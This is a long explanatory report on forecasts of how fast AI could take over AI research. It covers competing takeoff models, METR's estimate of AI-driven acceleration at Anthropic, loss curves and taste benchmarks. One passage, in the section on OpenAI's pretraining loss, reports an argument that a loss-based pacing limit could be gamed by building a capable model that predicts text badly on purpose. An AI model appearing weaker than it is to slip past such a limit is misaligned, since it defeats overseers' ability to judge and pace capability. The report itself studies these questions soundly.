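AI therefore reaches tasks of any length within ten times the first doubling time, whether it starts from tasks that take an hour or a fraction of a second. Lifland agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when it started from very short tasks. He told AXRP that Johnson and another critic, who writes as titotal, had found real problems in the timelines model. But he disagreed with nearly all of titotal's arguments about the value of such exercises.

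Lifland rejected the same complaint about takeoff, arguing that the model doesn't assume a software intelligence explosion, since a substantial share of its simulations don't contain one and the 90th percentile for ASI is later than 2100. He added that anyone could enter inputs that made an explosion less likely than not. But he sympathised with people who reject a model's framework rather than its settings, because he felt somewhat the same about GATE.

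Lifland is right that the forecast allows slow takeoffs. But its progress multipliers are fixed, so a sceptic who thinks a shortage of experiments would stop AI from making research 25 times faster has to replace those multipliers. Changing the inputs to either side's model can't settle the dispute, because the *AI 2027* forecast leaves out the growth in chips and output that Erdil and Barnett consider most important, and GATE leaves out the better research that more capable AI could do.

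### Disagreement among Epoch AI researchers

Epoch AI has no single view of these questions. In a 2025 podcast, Barnett expected economic growth to exceed 5% a year in 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected it to take 30 to 35 years or more.

Barnett argued that AI had advanced quickly in games, language and mathematics once researchers found the right approach to each and scaled it up. He suggested that perhaps only one or two major obstacles remained, such as getting AI to act sensibly on its own over a long task. Erdil replied that compute had grown about a billionfold in the previous decade, and that another thousandfold increase by 2030 might overcome only one more obstacle, not necessarily the most important one.

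Erdil also cited simple tests that AI models failed. In one, a password was hidden in one of ten files. Finding it paid $3, but opening each file cost $1, so the sensible choice was not to play, but the models played anyway. These failures were reasonable evidence about the models of early 2025, but AI agents have improved greatly since then.

Later writing from Epoch AI, including Potlogea and Ho's work on bottlenecks, is closer to Barnett's position. *How close is AI to taking my job*, published by Epoch AI, gives one researcher's forecasts of when AI will be able to do tasks from his own work, such as rebuilding GATE's web interface. He gave a 50% chance that AI could do one of these tasks by mid-2028. He didn't expect to lose his job by early 2029, so he too saw a gap between doing individual tasks and replacing a researcher.

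Erdil and Barnett have since left Epoch AI. They and Besiroglu, who also co-wrote GATE, founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate ordinary work.

### Who has changed position

| Forecaster | Affiliation | Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI | November 2023 | 99% of remote jobs automatable in 4 years |
| Cotra | Open Philanthropy | November 2023 | The same in 13 years |
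| Erdil | Epoch AI | November 2023 | The same in 40 years |
| Erdil | Epoch AI | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work in about 20 years |
| Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project | April 2025 | AI at the level of top experts in 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project | Early 2026 | The same in 2030 |

Erdil's forecast has moved furthest. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years, which brought his expected date forward from about 2063 to 2045 in less than a year and a half. He noted that most people would still consider this aggressive. In the podcast, he said he had underestimated progress in mathematics and the growth of AI companies' revenue, which he had thought might reach $30 to $100 billion a year after a decade. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed the top of that range.

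Erdil's doubts about takeoff changed less than his forecast dates. In April 2025 he still thought a software intelligence explosion was unlikely, and he saw no trend that implied full automation within two or three years. He also expected everyday abilities that people find easy to remain hard for AI. It isn't clear whether he or Barnett has reconsidered since METR's November estimate.

Kokotajlo's forecast moved later, then earlier again. The AI Futures Project subtitled its 2 April 2026 update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Cotra's view is now much closer to his than it was in 2023; in 2026 she wrote that AI was dramatically accelerating AI research. Lifland told AXRP that he finds slow takeoffs plausible but has studied them less, partly because they are harder to analyse and partly because people would have time to deal with them later.

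The significance of revenue remains disputed, though Erdil and Kokotajlo both treat it as evidence. In a 2026 exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, a commenter replied that examples of businesses struggling to adopt AI should count for little against such rapid revenue growth. Fast revenue growth fits Erdil and Barnett's prediction of wide deployment, but it also leads Kokotajlo to expect AI to automate research sooner.

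Barnett and Besiroglu offered an even-odds bet that no more than one of several AI milestones would occur by January 2026. The milestones included a score above 80% on every part of MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and a training run on $1 billion worth of computing. Traders in the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* at one point gave them an 8% chance of winning. The bet concerned how soon AI would reach these milestones, so its outcome is weak evidence about what happens after AI takes over research.

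The two groups don't seem to have bet against each other on the length of takeoff. In a forum thread about *AI 2027*, someone else offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but acknowledged that the offer wouldn't work for people who are certain that doom or utopia will soon follow human-level AI.

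## Observations that would favour a fast or a slow takeoff

The models disagree about the length of takeoff and about the period when humans and AI do research together. Researchers can already measure parts of that period, but they would learn the length of takeoff too late to help anyone prepare.

### What the models predict before full automation

GATE makes the most testable prediction about the returns to research. With its default exponent of 0.14 on research spending, doubling the pace of software progress would require

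2^(1/0.14) ≈ 140

times the spending. If software began improving twice as fast without anything close to that increase, GATE's equation would probably be wrong. The other models allow such a speed-up because AI adds to research labour directly.

Testing whether r is above 1 is harder. Researchers would have to compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of all research inputs, including staff, AI labour and experiment compute. The best time to test this is when AI labour surges while experiment compute grows at its usual rate. If software progress hardly speeds up, experiments are probably the bottleneck.

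The Full Takeoff Model (FTM) and *AI 2027* also predict how output per researcher rises as AI takes over tasks. Under the FTM's simplest formula, a tenfold gain in research labour would mean AI does between 54% and 90% of research tasks. In *AI 2027*, AI that does all the coding makes software improve five times faster. If the gain at that stage were much smaller, the later multipliers of 25 and 250 would look too high as well.

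Companies with few chips provide a test of the compute bottleneck. Suppose two companies have equal research labour, but one has a tenth of the other's experiment compute. The table gives the research speed of the company with less compute as a share of the other's, using the formula from the debate over experiment compute.

| Elasticity of substitution | With today's labour | When both have 1,000 times the labour |
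|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 0.83 | 28% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 10% |

If the elasticity is 1, as Davidson and Houlden assume, cheap AI labour leaves the gap unchanged, but if it is lower, the poorer company falls further behind. Real comparisons are harder to interpret because a company with fewer chips also runs fewer AI workers and can copy methods the leaders discovered.

In the AI Futures Model, improvements in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing experiments) can keep progress accelerating by themselves only if the value of experiments grows faster than the effort needed for each doubling of software. In Lifland's original median case, that effort grows by 24% with each doubling, so experiments must become more than 24% more valuable each time.

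Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* reports results on both sides of that threshold. If effective compute grows 12-fold each year, it doubles about every 3.3 months. Over that time, the top score for getting results with little chip time more than doubles, while the quality of the models' final results rises by about 17%. The chip-time result would support a very fast takeoff and the quality result a slower one, though neither measure exactly matches the AI Futures Model's definition of taste.

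METR found faster progress at Anthropic before world economic growth showed any acceleration. So far, this order of events fits *AI 2027* better than Erdil and Barnett's view that ordinary jobs will change first. Rapid growth in AI revenue fits both views.

| Observation | Would favour a fast takeoff | Would favour a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency per unit of research effort | Efficiency grows faster than all research inputs combined, as *AI 2027* implies | Efficiency grows more slowly than the inputs, as the *GATE* paper's settings imply |
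| Progress at companies with little compute | They keep pace as AI labour becomes cheap, as in Davidson and Houlden's equation | They fall further behind, as an elasticity well below 1 implies |
| Skill at choosing experiments | Each doubling of software makes experiments over 24% more valuable; *AI 2027* implies about 57% | The gain stays below 24%; Lifland's December 2025 median was 19% |
| Output per researcher as AI automates coding | Software improves about five times faster once AI does all the coding, as in *AI 2027* | Software progress levels off while coding keeps getting faster |
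| Order of events | Research accelerates before the wider economy, as in *AI 2027* | Growth and job losses come first, as Erdil and Barnett expect |

### Longer tasks and weaker judgement

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and estimates each model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The best public models reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers METR can check.

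The trend in METR's time horizons supports an early start to takeoff, because it suggests that AI will soon handle most coding. It is weaker evidence for a fast takeoff, since progress can be rapid without accelerating. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months. The pace in the updated plot is only about a tenth faster, although the two versions use different tasks.

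Since 2024, companies have put far more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. This could explain much of the recent speed of AI progress. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo thought it was a plausible reason for faster progress on METR's tasks and other benchmarks. He expected the pace to fall back once reinforcement learning used most of the training compute. METR's November figures show no such slowdown yet.

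Epoch AI also found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

Models did worse when METR tested their judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

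In a similar test, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to recycle known ideas, stop at a first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, which would be a serious weakness in AI that had to decide which of its own research to build on.

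In the same test, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two have nearly the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If models with similar scores differ this much at real work, a faster rise in the index need not mean an equally large gain in research ability. However, one organisation's tasks are a small sample, and AI can speed up research a great deal before it meets the standard for an employee.

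*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which is separate from *TasteVal*, tests whether models can recognise promising research by having them pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

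These results slightly favour a slower takeoff. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ±10 percentage points, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the newer models may be no worse than the old one. Experts also disagree about safety proposals, many of which nobody can check by experiment. AI companies can train their models on the results of thousands of capability experiments, and *TasteVal* found that models matched or outperformed human experts on that kind of work.

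### What OpenAI's pretraining loss shows

Companies first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then train it to reason and use tools. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data.

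Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in compute should reduce loss by less than the one before. Something about pretraining must have changed, unless the measurement is misleading.

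The change doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though OpenAI trained them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, so the new pace of improvement in loss looks high partly because the old one was so low. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted the same limitation, that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

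Besides better software, larger training runs could account for part of the fall in loss, since GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5. Better data could account for more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of public training methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer methods. The models were small, but the result suggests that OpenAI's curve may reflect training on more code, which could reduce loss on OpenAI's code more than it improved the models at other work.

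Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had little held-out data. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it built GPT-4o, which affects the loss per token, but that change came in 2024 and can't explain a break in 2026.

Loss may become less reliable as evidence if companies adopt Pachocki's proposal to use it for shared limits on AI development. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that developers could game such a limit. For example, a very capable model built never to use the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it is.

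### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR's study of Anthropic is the most direct evidence that AI has sped up AI research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The study's main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which relies mostly on tasks with clear answers.

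The Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the figures behind METR's estimate. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the index before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

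Public models alone would leave even more doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says they could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

Even if the acceleration is real, its cause is uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration applies only to October 2026, and other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

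Cotra estimates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. Training compute also contributes to progress, so software would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times faster than before. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour increases, labour would have to grow by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. She raises the estimate to about 10 times because faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

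A tenfold gain would put Anthropic well ahead of the updated FTM, in which AI can do about 20% of research tasks by the end of 2026. Under the FTM's formula, that share would multiply research labour by less than two, and a tenfold gain would require a share of at least 54%.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Cotra's other input has increased too. When AI makes researchers more productive, they can test more ideas, so Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. This is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. He uses an equation from Greenblatt:

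software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

For software to improve 2.5 times faster with no extra research compute, labour would have to grow 5.3 times. If labour and compute grew by the same factor, each would have to grow only 2.5 times. Labour would then supply 55% of the combined gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half.

His argument is a good reason to doubt the 80%, and it also bears on takeoff speed. AI researchers on a fixed supply of chips would get no extra experiment compute, so part of the acceleration at Anthropic would carry over to models in which compute keeps growing but not to the takeoff in *AI 2027*.

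Measurements of individual researchers don't settle the question either. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study in which AI sped up coding by a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR considers that too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey found an average speedup of 4 times, which is probably too high. The trend may be more reliable than the estimates themselves, because a constant bias affects it much less. The average in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, so the gain above normal speed doubled about every two months. Part of that rise came from one unusually strong model, and after correcting for it, Lifland and colleagues estimate a doubling time of about three and a half months.

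Existing evidence already fits GATE poorly. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year, but under GATE's default equation, quadrupling research spending makes software improve only 21% faster. GATE's defenders could reply that METR measured tasks with clear answers, whereas GATE models progress towards automating every task. They could also raise the model's returns to spending, but that would make its takeoff faster.

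### Why early evidence says little about later stages

All of this evidence comes from research that people still direct, on a growing supply of chips. A software intelligence explosion depends on the value of r after people have stopped contributing and, in the strictest case, after the supply of chips has stopped growing. Davidson and Houlden had to make five adjustments to estimate that value from today's evidence. More precise data on current research would improve their starting estimate but leave most of those adjustments as guesses. Automation would also change the ratio of labour to experiment compute by a factor of several hundred, far outside the range of the data.

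Early measurements are even less useful for finding the software ceiling. If r starts at 1.2 in Davidson and Houlden's model, each OOM of software progress lowers it by 0.2 when the ceiling is six OOMs away and by 0.075 when it is 16 away. To tell these cases apart after one OOM, researchers would have to detect a difference of about 0.13 in r, but the 90% interval for r in computer vision, the best-studied field, runs from 0.8 to 2.4.

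In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected little new evidence about takeoff speeds over the next year. He wrote in the AI Futures Project's post that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about particular parameters. The year produced more evidence than he expected, but he was mostly right that the modelling disputes mattered more. Forecasters who agreed on every measurement from 2026 could still disagree about whether to treat better AI as more workers, as in Davidson and Houlden's model, or as better-chosen experiments, as in his own.

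Evidence can still narrow some disputes about structure, as Anthropic's results do for GATE. Those results also exposed a fault in Kokotajlo's own model, under which so large a speed-up was very unlikely. Lifland and colleagues now think that each extra point on the capabilities index has been adding more research speed than the last. If that continued up to full automation, the initial speed-up would be larger than their model had assumed, whatever the value of r.

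### What companies could publish

AI companies could resolve much of the uncertainty about causes by publishing records they probably already keep. It would be most useful for them to report regularly how much more efficient their training has become and how much staff time, AI labour and experiment compute went into the improvement. OpenAI and Anthropic could also publish the training compute behind each point on their loss curves, which would separate the effects of larger runs from those of better software and data.

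Estimates of how much research improves efficiency also depend on how companies measure it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of an algorithm that makes small training runs 1.1 times more efficient and very large ones 4 times more efficient. If a company compares its current methods with those from years ago, it credits research with the full factor of 4, although most of that gain appeared only because training runs grew. If it instead compares each new method with the previous one every few months, at the scale it uses at the time, it excludes most of the gain that came from growth in scale. Davidson guesses that companies already do the latter, in which case growing scale hardly inflates their estimates. He asks them to publish the data so that others can check.

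Experiments inside companies would be better evidence of what AI contributes. A company could randomly assign some teams an older AI model, or less experiment compute, for a few weeks and compare their results with those of other teams. Because the company would choose the teams, it could avoid the problem in METR's coding study, where people decided whether to take part. Kokotajlo would like a high-quality study of coding speed every six months. He also wants to know how AI's performance improves as it spends longer on a task, and how far that is from human performance.

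Companies could measure research taste by recording whether a person or an AI proposed each experiment, how much compute the experiment used and how useful the result was. Unlike *TasteVal*, these records would cover large experiments and the choice of which problems to study.

Commercial secrecy is the main obstacle. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's loss figures would help competitors but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that. Companies could reveal less by publishing growth rates instead of totals, since estimates of r depend on how fast efficiency and research inputs grow and don't require details of the methods.
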